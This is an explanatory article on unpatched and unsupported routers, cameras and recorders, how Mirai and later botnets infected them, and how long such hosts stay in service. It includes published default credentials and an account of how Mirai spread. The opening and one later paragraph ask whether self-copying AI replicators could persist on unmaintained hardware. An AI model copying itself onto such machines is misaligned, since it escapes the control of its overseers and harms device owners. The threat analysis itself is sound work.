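# Never-patched devices: when replacement is the only way malware loses its hosts, and whether AI replicators could live on unmaintained hardware

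## What is a never-patched device, and what counts as removing it?

An embedded device is a computer inside a product that people buy for some other purpose, such as a home router, security camera, digital video recorder (DVR) or printer. Its factory-installed software is called firmware. Like all software, firmware contains mistakes, and one that lets an outsider take control of the device is a vulnerability. The maker fixes it by publishing a patch, which for most of these products is a new firmware file that the device must load to replace the old one.

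A never-patched device is one whose flawed software will never be replaced with a fixed version. The device usually keeps working. A camera with a known security flaw in its firmware still films normally, so its owner sees no reason to touch it, and it stays open to attack until somebody unplugs it. Criminals gather such devices into botnets, sets of infected machines under one operator's command. They use botnets to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic (a distributed denial-of-service attack, or DDoS), or they rent the devices out as proxies, which relay a customer's traffic so that it appears to come from the victim's home.

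A piece of malware's host pool is all the machines in service that it could take over. When nobody patches, how fast the pool shrinks depends on what people do with old hardware. That rate matters for ordinary botnets, and it may also matter for self-copying AI systems, which would need machines to run on.

### Why the patch never arrives

Some devices have no working route for a fix, or have a password that the owner cannot change. The best-documented examples are DVRs and cameras built around boards from XiongMai Technologies, which sold hardware and basic software to manufacturers that put their own brands on the finished products. *Mirai Botnet*, an account of the 2016 attacks by the security firm Flashpoint, traced the username "root" and the password "xc3511" to these boards. The password is stored in the firmware. A startup script launches Telnet, an old remote-login service, every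 time the device boots, and the device has no tools for turning it off. Owners could set a new password on the device's web page and think the device was safe, but Krebs on Security (2018) reported that this did not change the hard-coded accounts. Flashpoint counted more than 500,000 exposed devices of this type on public internet addresses.

XiongMai eventually fixed the flaws in new products, according to SEC Consult's *Xiong-Who?! And Why We Care*, while botnet operators kept looking for the old ones. A device's location can also block a fix. *Automated Dynamic Firmware Analysis at Scale* (2015) mentions devices buried in roadways, where an update that requires physical access is nearly impossible. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* (2017) stretches the never-patched category too far by including every device that Mirai infected, on the ground that none had a way to update its firmware,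 but Deutsche Telekom's routers, described below, did have one.

Other devices can be updated, but their maker has stopped writing updates. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and two partner agencies, calls a device unsupported when its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects and no longer issues patches for it. Makers and researchers also use the term "end of life", which in the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* means that the maker has stopped selling the product as well as supporting it.

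An unsupported device grows more dangerous with time because people keep finding flaws in old products, and a device with no known flaw when support ends can easily have one later. *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the D-Link DSL-2640B, whose support ended in May 2013. In 2020 researchers found five new vulnerabilities in it, and D-Link announced that it would fix none of them. Of the 294 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues collected for D-Link's end-of-life models, 182 came to light after support had ended.

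Wang and colleagues found that makers sometimes patch serious flaws in products after support has ended, but only irregularly and for some of the affected models, and attackers can bypass some of these patches. A partial release can also increase the risk to the models left out, since an attacker can study the patch and then search the unpatched firmware for the same flaw.

The remaining devices are those for which a fix exists but nobody installs it. *Automated Dynamic Firmware Analysis at Scale* pointed out that owners of home and small-office equipment decide for themselves if and when to upgrade, and many never do. Updating is tedious, and the FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026) notes that it often means going through the device's administration panel or loading the new firmware by hand. *CROSSCON* (2024) cites an analysis of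 1,061,284 internet-connected devices on which the installed firmware was on average 19.2 months old. That figure may overstate neglect, since firmware can also be old because the maker has published nothing newer.

Who can still fix a device depends on why it is unpatched. If the maker has published a fix for a router, the owner can install it, or an internet provider with remote access can. Only the maker can fix an unsupported router, and it has usually said that it won't. For a XiongMai camera with a fixed password, the realistic remedies are to put it behind a firewall or throw it away. A device can also move from one situation to another. A router that missed available updates will eventually lose support, and even with the last firmware installed, it will then be exposed to every flaw found after that date.

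### How Mirai took over a device

Mirai, the malware that made these devices notorious, appeared in August 2016 and controlled about 600,000 of them at its peak that November. At first it spread by logging in with factory-set usernames and passwords that owners had not changed, so it needed no software flaw. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs how it worked from its published source code and seven months of network measurements.

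An infected device sent connection requests to random internet addresses on the two ports Telnet commonly uses. When another device answered, the bot tried ten username and password pairs drawn at random from a list of 62 factory logins. Once a pair worked, the bot sent the victim's address and login to a report server. A separate program, the loader, then logged in, identified the device's processor and system, and installed a matching copy of the malware. The new bot deleted its own file, disguised its process name, and killed both rival malware and the remote-login services a rival might use to get in. It then scanned for more victims while waiting for attack orders. The malware infected nearly 65,000 devices in the first 20 hours. According to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025), later variants share the same core strategy.

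The malware had deleted its file and ran only in working memory, so a reboot wiped it. The reboot also restarted Telnet with the same factory login. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* adds that most of these devices keep their files in temporary memory that empties at power-off, so if a defender logs in and closes the open port, the next power cut undoes that repair too.

By a rough calculation, the malware would return about an hour after a reboot. Ullrich (2017), in *The Mirai Botnet*, estimated a year after the outbreak that Mirai-type scans hit an average internet address about once every ten minutes. If a device accepts one of the 62 logins on the list, and each scan tries 10 of them with equal probability, roughly one scan in six succeeds. The calculation is rough because variants carried their own lists, and Ullrich saw many connection attempts fail, probably because the scanning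 devices could not keep up. But even if reinfection took a full day, an owner who rebooted every week would have a clean device only about one day in seven.

This is why CISA's *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*, from October 2016, tells owners to disconnect the device, reboot it, and change the password before reconnecting it. CISA also warned users of Sierra Wireless gateways that a reboot removes Mirai, but that a gateway that keeps its default password will probably be infected again. The owner of a XiongMai recorder can't follow this advice because the password can't be changed.

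A new password would not stop all malware. TheMoon, which has infected routers since at least 2014, does not need to log in, according to the FBI. It looks for an open port and sends a command to a vulnerable script on the router.

A reboot does not always clear the infection either. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) describes how Mozi, a descendant of Mirai, copies itself into the folders from which a device starts its programs, so it runs again after a restart. Hajime, a relative of Mozi, has no such mechanism and instead infects the device again. On some router models, the operators of AVrecon, which turned routers into proxies for sale, replaced the firmware with a version that contained the malware and silently disabled the update function. The FBI considers those devices "essentially permanently infected". On other models, a power cycle removed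 AVrecon, but in at least one case the operators' server detected the loss and infected the device again through the same flaw.

### Clearing an infection and removing a host

Clearance means that an infection ends but the device stays in use and vulnerable. Removal means that the malware can no longer infect the device. Ullrich made the same distinction when he estimated how long Mirai would last. He counted a system as removed only if someone had patched it, retired it or put it behind a firewall. He didn't count reboots, because a rebooted system would catch the malware again almost at once.

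Patching can work fast when devices have a way to receive updates. In November 2016 a Mirai variant began to exploit a flaw in the remote-management system of home routers, and Deutsche Telekom customers lost their connections. The company sent out a fix through its automatic update mechanism, which required little effort from customers. The number of infected routers then fell, though not immediately, and Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the routers may have needed a reboot before the patch took effect.

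A patch stops the next infection but may leave the current one running, so the FBI warns that installing an update may not clean a router that AVrecon already controls. A reboot may clear the current infection but does not prevent another.

A filter, such as a firewall or a block at the internet provider, keeps attackers from reaching the flaw but doesn't fix it. The device leaves the pool of devices that can be infected only for as long as the filter works, and Ullrich adds that the firewall may itself be vulnerable. Retiring the device requires no upkeep, because nobody can infect it while it is unplugged, though a second owner might plug it in again.

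A falling count of infections can be misleading because the devices may still be vulnerable. In March 2026, police and partner agencies in several countries shut down SocksEscort, a service that sold access to routers infected with AVrecon. The FBI believes it had sold access to about 369,000 devices since 2020. The operation cut customers off from the network, but it left old routers with known flaws as open to the next operator as before.

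### Measuring how hosts come and go

Six quantities describe the process. The examples are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Service lifetime | Time from a device's first use until someone unplugs it for good | A router in use from 2014 to 2022 has a service lifetime of eight years |
| Infection lifetime | Time that one infection lasts on one device | Malware arrives on Monday at noon and a power cut wipes it on Tuesday at noon: one day |
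| Retirement rate (μ) | Share of devices in service that owners withdraw per unit of time | Owners discard 10 of every 100 cameras each year: 10% a year, or a mean service lifetime of ten years if the rate stays constant |
| Clearance rate (γ) | Rate at which infections end while the device stays in use and vulnerable | Infections that last two days on average end at a rate of 0.5 per day |
| Half-life | Time in which half of a group disappears | Of 1,000 infected recorders, 500 remain after one half-life and 250 after two |
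| Reproduction number (R0) | New infections that one infected host causes before its own infection ends, when all other hosts are still uninfected | A camera that infects three others before a reboot wipes it gives an R0 of 3; below 1, the outbreak dies out |

On many devices an infection ends at the next reboot, but the hardware can stay online for years. Wang and colleagues found nearly 300,000 devices still online five years after their support had ended. Böck and colleagues followed the Hajime and Mozi botnets for more than eight months and found that infection lifetimes differed between the two and could depend on the infected device's network. Such lifetimes are hard to measure. They identified bots by ID number, but a Mozi bot generates a new number after every restart, so a camera that reboots and reinfects itself can look like two short infections.

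Half-lives can also overstate how quickly vulnerable devices are removed. Ullrich fitted two half-lives to the decline in Mirai's scans, 12 days for about two thirds of the infected systems and 150 days for the rest. He counted scans on one port, which later versions of Mirai used less, so part of the decline may reflect a change in the malware rather than the removal of vulnerable devices.

The size of the pool also depends on how many devices enter it. Ullrich thought in 2017 that shops were probably still selling devices vulnerable to Mirai. Each newly discovered flaw in an unsupported model also makes the surviving units potential hosts for any malware that uses the flaw. Antonakakis and colleagues expected the risk from unsupported devices to keep growing unless someone took them offline.

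If no patch comes and no filter blocks the malware, does the number of vulnerable devices fall only as fast as people replace them? An AI replicator is an AI system that copies itself, or the software that runs it, to other machines without human help. Could one also live on unmaintained hardware? Mirai's hosts were weak computers. Most of them scanned at an estimated rate below 250 bytes per second, which Antonakakis and colleagues took as a hint of weak processors or slow connections. Such a device can relay traffic or commands for a model that runs elsewhere. It is much less clear whether machines able to run the model itself stay unmaintained for as long.

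## How long do unsupported devices stay in use?

In June 2020, Wang and colleagues began looking for devices that were still online after their makers had stopped supporting them. They used the makers' own lists of unsupported products, which by November covered 894 models from D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear. They looked up each model on ZoomEye, a search engine that scans the internet and identifies the devices connected to it. By May 2021 they had run 39 searches, roughly one a week. The last search found 2,166,088 active devices from only 159 of the 894 models. About 1.11 million were routers and 0.98 million were cameras.

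The 293,478 devices that had been without support for more than five years belonged to 73 models, only 19 of which had more than 1,000 devices left. The D-Link DSL-2640B alone accounted for 125,907 devices, or 43% of the group, eight years after its support ended. D-Link's DIR-600 router lost support in December 2010, and the team still found 31,507 of them in its last search. The true five-year figure is probably higher, because TP-Link's list gives no end-of-support dates, so the team could not include TP-Link devices.

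The total stayed level from week to week, apart from a jump in November 2020 when the team added models. Wang and colleagues had expected a steady decline, and they suggest that new units were replacing discarded ones, since Amazon was still selling 40 of D-Link's unsupported models. The flat total is weak evidence that the pool isn't shrinking, because the list of models stayed the same for only six months after November. If owners retire 10% of devices a year, about 5% would have gone in that time, and a count this rough could easily miss that drop.

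The team's own test of the search engine shows how rough the count is. They picked ten models at random, contacted up to 500 of the devices that ZoomEye listed for each, and checked whether a device of that model answered. Depending on the model, between 24% and 70% of the entries were correct. Across all ten, ZoomEye listed 39,274 devices, and the team's estimates of the real number add up to 17,093, or 44%. During the weekly searches they also contacted listed addresses to remove dead entries, but ZoomEye provides at most 10,000 detailed records, so they can't have checked every DSL-2640B in any one search. If 44% of the whole total were real, about 940,000 devices would remain.

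Other limits suggest that the true figure is higher. The study covers only three makers, and the D-Link and TP-Link lists came from their American websites. A scan also misses any device behind a firewall or another router. This matters less for malware such as Mirai, whose scans mostly find the same devices as the search engine, than for estimates of lifetimes, because a camera moved behind a firewall drops out of the count while it keeps running.

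### Counts since 2021

Wang, Jiang and colleagues kept counting for more than two years. The longer version of their study, *An Empirical Study on the Insecurity of End-of-Life (EoL) IoT Devices* (November 2023), reported more than 3 million active unsupported devices, of which more than 1 million had been without support for over five years. Some of the increase from the earlier version is expected, since more models pass the five-year mark every month.

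The most recent large count dates from April and May 2025. In *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the firmware of 566 router and camera models from eight brands in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's hardware. They attacked it with 54 exploits, scripts that take advantage of a known flaw, and at least one exploit worked on 312 of the models. The team searched ZoomEye for these models and found about 1.88 million devices whose support had ended and about 60,800 that were still supported.

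The thirty-to-one ratio probably exaggerates the difference between old and new products. Most of the exploits were more than four years old, so recent models were less likely to fail the test. The total also can't be compared with the 2021 figure to show a trend, because the two studies covered different models and ZoomEye's counts vary too much. Tay and colleagues found more than 150,000 units of one D-Link router, the DIR-632. ZoomEye had listed 2,317 in the 2021 test, when the model was already unsupported. A discontinued router can hardly have become sixty times more common in four years, so ZoomEye more likely changed how it recognises the model.

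Smaller studies at least show how old some surviving devices are. *TORCHLIGHT* (2025), a study of attacks on internet-connected devices, found about 6,000 exposed units of the Netgear DG834Gv5, a router that had been out of support for 13 years. *Am I Infected?* (2025) reports that a Japanese service that checks home devices for security problems found 42 unsupported models among its users. The models included Panasonic cameras sold between 2007 and 2012, NEC routers from 2010 to 2016, and QNAP storage devices from 2009 to 2015.

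Old software is a less reliable guide to the age of the hardware. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a report from the internet-scanning company Censys, counted more than 500,000 hosts in July 2026 that still ran Boa, a small web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005. More than 82,000 of them exposed a camera. But Boa often reaches products through chip makers' software kits, so a camera running it may be fairly new. The count does show that a newly bought device can bring a very old component into use.

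### How long owners keep a device

None of these counts shows how long devices stay in use, because they cover only the surviving devices and not the number sold. A flaw in some Netgear routers provided a rare exception. *The Internet of Things Old and Unmanaged* (Plonka and Boschi, 2016) describes how, in May 2003, the flawed routers were sending a flood of requests to a single public time server, a machine that tells other computers the correct time. Researchers could therefore count the routers by watching the server's traffic instead of scanning for them. Netgear had made about 700,000 of these routers before it removed the flaw in 2003.

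Until 2016, researchers tracked how many routers were still sending requests. *Internet of Things*, a summary in the IETF Journal from the body that writes internet standards, reports that some devices clearly lasted more than a decade and that neither a straight line nor simple exponential decay fitted the decline well. Plonka and Boschi's paper was not peer reviewed and covers one maker's routers from the early 2000s, but it follows a group of known size for 13 years, which the later censuses could not do.

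*Researchers race against routers and hackers*, an Arizona State University article about Tay's work, gives the service life of network hardware as "six, eight or even ten years" but provides no supporting data. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users expected connected devices to stay in use for about ten years on average, though people may well throw devices away sooner than they expect. Neither figure is specific to video recorders or TV boxes, whose lifetimes may differ from those of routers.

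The reasons people keep old devices are better documented. *Balancing Security and Longevity* (Keleher, Barrera and Chiasson, 2024) found that security does not directly motivate owners to stop using a connected device, and that losing some function often matters more. In a December 2024 survey of 2,130 Americans, described in Consumer Reports' *Hey Siri, Are You a Zombie?*, 43% of those with a connected device had not known at their last purchase that it might lose software support. Of the owners who noticed that a device had lost support, only 39% had heard it from the manufacturer. Others found out from the media or when the device stopped working.

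This suggests that the end of support has little effect on when devices are retired. If a router still provides a connection, its owner will probably keep it until it breaks, becomes too slow or no longer works with a new internet service. The retirement rate would then depend mainly on the age of the hardware.

### Two ways to model retirement

The simplest model uses a constant retirement rate. With a mean service lifetime of seven years, that rate is about 14% a year, and the share of a batch still running after t years is

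S(t) = e^(−t/7).

Under this model, a ten-year-old router is as likely to be taken out of use within the next year as a new one. This simplifies the arithmetic, but it is a strange assumption for hardware, which wears out and becomes obsolete.

Statisticians who estimate how much electronic waste a country will produce usually use a Weibull curve instead. It has one more parameter:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k).

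The scale λ stretches or compresses the curve along the time axis, and the shape k determines how the retirement rate changes with age. For any k, 63% of the batch has left service by age λ. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to the first one. If k is above 1, the rate rises as devices get older. If k is below 1, the rate falls, so a device that has survived its first years becomes less likely to be retired in a given year.

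With k = 2 and a mean of seven years, λ is about 7.9 years, and the retirement rate rises from about 3% a year at age one to 16% at age five and 32% at age ten. The value k = 2 is illustrative and does not come from data on routers or cameras.

In this example, a maker sells a model evenly over three years and supports it for two more, and the mean service lifetime is seven years. When support ends, the units are between two and five years old, so the share still running is the average of S(t) over those ages. For the constant rate, that average is (7/3) × (e^(−2/7) − e^(−5/7)), or 61%. The same method gives the shares at the other dates.

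| Date | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales end (year 3) | 81% | 95% |
| Support ends (year 5) | 61% | 82% |
| Five years after support ends (year 10) | 30% | 32% |
| Ten years after support ends (year 15) | 15% | 6% |

In both models, most units are still running when support ends, and almost a third remain five years later. The average unit spends 4.3 of its seven years without support under the constant rate, and 3.8 years under the Weibull curve. Longer support, whether voluntary or required by law, would reduce that unsupported time, but someone who buys the last unit in year three still gets only two years of updates.

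The choice of curve matters most at the two ends. If devices wear out with age, assuming a constant rate underestimates how many are still in use when support stops and overestimates the number left ten years later by more than a factor of two. The devices still in use then could matter more to malware that needs only a modest number of hosts.

The evidence on late survivors is mixed. The DIR-600 and the DG834Gv5 show that some devices last a very long time, but without sales figures nobody can say whether the tens of thousands of surviving DIR-600s are 2% of the original number or 20%. The number of flawed Netgear routers did not fall along a simple exponential curve, which counts against a constant retirement rate for that group. A Weibull curve with k = 2, where the retirement rate rises with age, may not describe real households well either, because some owners replace a router whenever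 they change provider and others leave one in a cupboard until it fails. The first group's routers go out of use early, so the average retirement rate of the remaining devices can fall over time even if each device wears out.

### Flaws found after support ends

In the D-Link data, the 182 flaws found after support ended affected 68 models. Thirty-three of these models still had devices online, 673,511 in total. Researchers found 16 flaws in the DIR-600 between 2013 and 2019, years after its support ended.

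Tay and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They counted 467 combinations of a model and an exploit that works on it. In 328 of these cases, the flaw became known after the model's support had ended. The number of new cases keeps rising after support ends and begins to level off only after three or four years. In the example above, 35% to 41% of all units sold would still be running four years after support ended, and attackers would by then know most of the flaws they would ever know.

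Patches released after support ends do little to change this. Wang and colleagues chose six flaws that D-Link had fixed in at least one model after support ended, and searched the firmware of its other models for the same flaws. They found 97 cases in which a model had one of them. D-Link had published a working fix for 28 cases, a faulty fix for 17 and no fix for the other 52. Models were much more likely to get a working fix if the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of flaws, listed them as affected. Listed models got one in 11 of 16 cases, and unlisted models in 17 of 81.

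Even a published fix may not work on the owner's device. In 2020 the team bought a D-Link DIR-818LW, three years after support ended, and tried to update it. The two newest firmware files would not install. One was identical to a file meant for a different hardware version of the same router, so D-Link had probably published the wrong file. On another model, the DAP-1522, a 2013 firmware release fixed a flaw, but a 2015 release reintroduced it.

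Wang and colleagues found that 92% of the active unsupported D-Link devices (1,172,443) belonged to a model with at least one known security flaw, and 518,936 belonged to a model with a high-risk flaw. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the team counted by model and a scan doesn't show whether an owner has installed a fix.

Tay and colleagues avoided that problem by testing the newest firmware available for each model. An exploit still worked on 181 models that the maker had never listed as affected, so even an owner who had installed every update would have had a vulnerable device. The team estimated that between 0.84 and 1.24 million such devices were online. When they checked 60 of their unlisted cases by hand, 13 were wrong, but in nine of those the exploit had triggered a different flaw.

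Attackers exploit these unsupported devices. *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026), a report by VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, covers the flaws that attackers used in 2025 against routers and other equipment that connects a network to the internet. Of these flaws, 42.5% affected products that had reached the end of their life or probably had. Among the flaws that botnets used, the share was 65%.

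## How long have Mirai and its descendants lasted on such devices?

A botnet on old routers and cameras can look short-lived or almost permanent, depending on what one measures. A single infection may end within hours, but the botnet can survive for years if new infections replace the lost ones. The pool of vulnerable devices can outlast the botnet, because a camera stays vulnerable after one operator loses it, and another can infect it later. Most published figures give the number of infected devices in one botnet at one moment, not how long each device stayed infected or how many others were vulnerable.

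### Mirai's first seven months

Antonakakis and colleagues traced Mirai's start to 1 August 2016, when one machine at an American hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. About 40 minutes after that scan ended, infected devices began scanning, 834 of them in the first minute and 11,000 within ten minutes. The number of infected devices doubled about every 76 minutes at first. Two worms of the early 2000s had grown faster, with Code Red doubling every 37 minutes and Blaster every nine. Mirai can't have kept up its early pace for more than a few hours, because at that pace it would have grown from 11,000 devices to 64,500 in a little over three hours, and 64,500 was its total after 20 hours.

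The team counted infections with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that records whatever traffic arrives. Mirai's scans were easy to recognise because one field in each packet contained the packet's destination address instead of the usual random number. Over seven months such packets came from 55.4 million addresses, but the botnet never had more than about 600,000 devices at once. Internet providers often give a home connection a new address, so one camera can appear under dozens of addresses. The team therefore counted only the hosts that were scanning at the start of each hour.

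By that measure, Mirai had 200,000 to 300,000 hosts in September 2016, 600,000 at the end of November and roughly 100,000 in late February 2017. The November peak came from the router flaw that also cut off Deutsche Telekom's customers. The flaw exposed a new group of devices, mostly in Europe, but prompt patching had protected most of them by 10 December. The original hosts in South America and Southeast Asia had no such patch.

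Their numbers fell too, from about 300,000 in late September to 100,000 five months later. Replacement alone would have removed only about 8% in that time if owners kept these devices for five years on average. The largest losses were in a few networks, one of which lost 98.5% of its infected devices, so internet providers probably intervened.

Individual botnets grew and shrank faster than the total number of infected devices. After the source code became public at the end of September 2016, rivals started their own versions, and the team found 33 separate groups of command servers. It estimated their relative sizes from the server names that devices looked up through one large American internet provider. The original botnet, which had attacked Krebs on Security and the hosting company OVH, was the largest until early October, when two newer ones overtook it. Because each version killed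 its rivals on a device, many cameras probably stayed infected under a new operator.

### What the decline on port 2323 measured

The two half-lives that Ullrich fitted, 12 days for two thirds of the infected systems and 150 days for the rest, come from a year of scans on port 2323, one of the two ports that the original Mirai tried. With t in days, the share still scanning is

N(t)/N(0) = (2/3) × 2^(−t/12) + (1/3) × 2^(−t/150).

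The last column below gives the share of devices that would remain if they disappeared only when their owners replaced them, at a constant rate and after five years on average.

| Time | Ullrich's fit | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 41% | 98% |
| 90 days | 22% | 95% |
| 1 year | 6% | 82% |
| 3 years | 0.2% | 55% |

After a year, practically all the remaining systems belong to the slow group, and even that group, with a half-life of 150 days, shrinks far too fast for hardware replacement to explain. If devices stayed in service for five years on average, replacement alone would give a half-life of 3.5 years (5 × ln 2), more than eight times as long. For replacement alone to produce a 150-day half-life, owners would have to discard their routers and recorders after seven months on average.

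Some of the decline was probably real, since providers did clear infected devices from their networks. But a device could also drop out of Ullrich's count while still infected, because later versions of Mirai used port 2323 less. For example, if a recorder running the original Mirai rebooted and a newer version that ignored port 2323 reached it first, the recorder would be infected again but would no longer scan the port Ullrich was watching. Reboots constantly made devices available to whichever malware arrived next, so a change like this could have spread through much of the population within weeks. Antonakakis and colleagues found that variants came to target 11 protocols besides Telnet.

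Ullrich's other numbers support this explanation. By September 2017, only 5,000 to 10,000 addresses a day were scanning port 2323, while 100,000 to 150,000 were scanning port 23, the standard Telnet port, though some of those belonged to other bots. He estimated that more than 100,000 systems were infected in total, about as many as Antonakakis and colleagues had counted in February. Their methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the two figures suggest that infections stayed roughly level for half a year while port 2323 scans declined.

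The 0.2% after three years is therefore a poor forecast for Mirai as a whole, and Ullrich did not use it as one. He expected Mirai to last a few more years, partly because it rarely disturbs its host. SQL Slammer, an earlier worm, disrupted local networks enough to force repairs, whereas the owner of an infected camera may notice nothing.

### Infection lifetimes in Hajime and Mozi

Telescope data on Mirai show when a device was scanning, but researchers can't use them to track a device after its address changes. Böck and colleagues could track individual infections in Hajime and Mozi because each bot in these networks has an ID. Both botnets are peer-to-peer, so infected devices pass instructions to one another without a central server. The researchers' software joined both networks, found bots by requesting contacts from other bots, and tried to contact each known bot every minute from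 July 2022 to February 2023.

| | Hajime | Mozi |
|---|---|---|
| Median infection lifetime | 5.55 hours | 7.32 hours |
| Mean infection lifetime | 96.7 hours | 41.13 hours |
| Average number of bots per day | 14,303 | 17,125 |
| Average change in size per day | −11.5 bots | −1.3 bots |

Half of the Hajime infections ended within five and a half hours, but some lasted so long that the mean was four days. An earlier study had found a median of five hours in 2018, so the typical duration had hardly changed in four years.

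The gap between median and mean rules out a constant clearance rate. If every infection had the same chance of ending in each hour, the mean would be 1.44 times the median, or eight hours for Hajime. A single clearance rate would have to be about 3 per day to match Hajime's median and 0.25 per day to match its mean. Devices probably differ widely in how often they restart, and Böck and colleagues suspect that device type and network both play a part.

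Hajime's mean lifetime may also be too high. The team measured each lifetime from the first to the last sighting of an ID, so any long silence in between counts as infected time. About 9,800 new IDs appeared each day, and if each had lasted four days, nearly 40,000 bots would have been active at once, far more than the team found. The same calculation for Mozi gives about 21,000, much closer to its observed size.

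This turnover barely changed the size of the two botnets. Over the eight months, the researchers recorded 2.1 million IDs in Hajime and about 2.6 million in Mozi, or roughly 150 IDs for every bot active on an average day. They concluded that most apparent arrivals and departures were devices rebooting and coming back under new IDs.

The daily losses add up to about 2,800 bots for Hajime over the whole period, a fifth of its average size, and about 300 for Mozi, or 2%. If devices were replaced after five years on average, replacement would have removed about 12% of the bots. Mozi may have lost so few because newly connected devices made up for discarded ones, but the measurements are not precise enough to tell. A third Mozi crawler, added in July 2022, raised the Mozi count, and a software fault lowered the Hajime count for about a month that winter.

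Nobody was actively developing either botnet by then. Hajime had received no update since 2018, and Mozi's operators had been arrested in June 2021. Mozi was still infecting new devices more than a year and a half after the arrests, because each bot searches for more devices to infect without commands from an operator.

Hajime and Mozi spread through factory passwords and flaws that had been public for years, including a D-Link router flaw from 2015 and a Netgear flaw from 2016. Their hosts were therefore unpatched or badly configured, and an unknown share were also no longer supported. On any given day, less than 1% of the infected addresses appeared in both botnets, and researchers found only 611 possible cases of one botnet taking a device from the other. Early versions of Mirai competed for the same devices because they all guessed similar passwords. Hajime and Mozi each also exploited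 flaws that the other did not, so the size of one botnet is a poor guide to the total number of devices that could be infected.

### How long attackers keep using a flaw

The exploits that malware uses are indirect evidence about the pool of vulnerable devices, since attackers have little reason to keep trying a flaw that no longer yields any. In *No Spring Chicken*, Al Alsadi, Sameshima and colleagues (2022) examined malware from 2015 to 2020 that targeted connected devices. They ran thousands of files in an isolated test system and took apart one file from each group of similar files by hand. They found 63 exploits against 68 vulnerabilities, then searched an older collection for the same exploits to see how far back each one went.

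The exploits had been in use for an average of 23 months, measured from the first file that contained each one to the last. The real figure must be higher, because most were still present in the newest files when the study ended. Only five exploits appeared briefly and then vanished.

Attackers first used a vulnerability in malware an average of 29 months after it was published, with a median of 26 months. All the malware files from 2015 and 2016 relied on guessing passwords, and when attackers turned to software flaws in 2017, they began with old ones. Together, the two averages mean that a typical exploit was still in circulation more than four years after the flaw became public.

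For flaws published between September 2018 and August 2020, the average delay was only 129 days. Part of that difference comes from the method, because a flaw published in 2019 and first exploited in 2022 could not appear in data that end in 2020.

Al Alsadi and colleagues take the long use of old exploits as a sign that patching does not defeat these attacks. That is plausible, but an exploit's presence in a malware file doesn't prove that it still works on many devices. Mirai's code is public, malware authors copy from one another, and including an extra exploit takes almost no effort. By late 2020 a single file could contain 35 exploits, up from nine in 2018. Showing that the old devices are still there requires counts of actual infections.

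### Two botnets on the same router models

Police shut down the proxy service SocksEscort in March 2026, 16 or 17 years after it began, but its router botnet was much younger. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2023), the service started in 2009 by selling access to thousands of hacked PCs. In July 2023, KrebsOnSecurity described AVrecon, the malware that supplied SocksEscort's routers, as two years old. American authorities trace the sale of the router connections back to 2020, so by that dating the router botnet lasted five to six years.

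SocksEscort also probably used far fewer routers than the 369,000 compromised devices the FBI reports. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware and Defrauded Thousands* gives 369,000 as the number of different internet addresses the service had offered since the summer of 2020. Home routers change address, as the 55.4 million addresses behind Mirai's scans show, so one router can account for several addresses. In February 2026 customers could choose from about 8,000 infected routers, 2,500 of them in the United States. VPNCentral's *US and European authorities disrupt SocksEscort proxy network* cites an estimate by the network company Lumen of about 20,000 infected devices in an average week. A weekly total includes routers that dropped out after a day or two, so it should exceed the number for sale at one time.

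The botnet had already survived one attempt to stop it. In July 2023 Lumen blocked traffic to the botnet's control servers, and the number of available proxies plummeted, according to Spur's *Christmas in July*. A news report reposted by Fixed Intel says that the operators later returned to normal business with 15 control servers, and that Lumen had seen 280,000 victim addresses since the beginning of 2025.

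The FBI lists about 1,200 targeted models. Some were no longer supported, and others were still supported but their owners had not installed patches. The FBI gives no numbers for either group. The 20 most common models included two D-Link routers, the DIR-850L and the DIR-818LW.

The same two models soon turned up in another botnet. *4,300+ Outdated Routers Hijacked in Stealthy Spy Infrastructure by AryStinger malware* (Paganini, 2026) reports that on 12 March 2026, the day after the operation against SocksEscort, the Chinese research team XLab noticed a single address spreading an unknown program through flaws disclosed in 2013 and 2016. XLab named the program AryStinger. By June, the team had counted at least 4,300 infected routers and the total was still rising, according to The Hacker News' *AryStinger Malware Infects 4,300 Legacy Routers to Build Reconnaissance Proxy Network* (2026).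 The operators use the routers to scan other networks and hide where their traffic comes from.

Malwarebytes' *Thousands of D-Link routers under control of AryStinger botnet* (2026) identifies the DIR-850L and DIR-818LW as the botnet's main hosts and describes both as long past the end of their support. Support for the DIR-818LW, the model whose update failed when Wang and colleagues tried it in 2020, had ended about nine years before the report. New malware could still infect thousands of these unsupported routers through flaws at least ten years old.

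Most of AryStinger's hosts may never have belonged to SocksEscort, and the timing does not show that routers passed from SocksEscort to AryStinger. *Тысячи заражённых D-Link, сбои связи как маскировка реальной компрометации* (Antipov, 2026) reports that almost half of AryStinger's infections were in South Korea and about a third in China, while nearly a third of the routers SocksEscort last listed were American. If the two botnets infected mostly different routers, more of these old models were still in service than either had infected.

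### Mirai's relatives in 2026

Mirai's code is still in use ten years after it appeared. In early March 2026, the internet company Akamai recorded attacks that tried to install a Mirai variant on D-Link DIR-823X routers. These were the first reported attacks on a flaw that researchers had disclosed in March 2025, and D-Link had stopped supporting the routers by September 2025. Akamai observed the attacks on honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers, so we know that someone was looking for these routers but not how many the malware infected.

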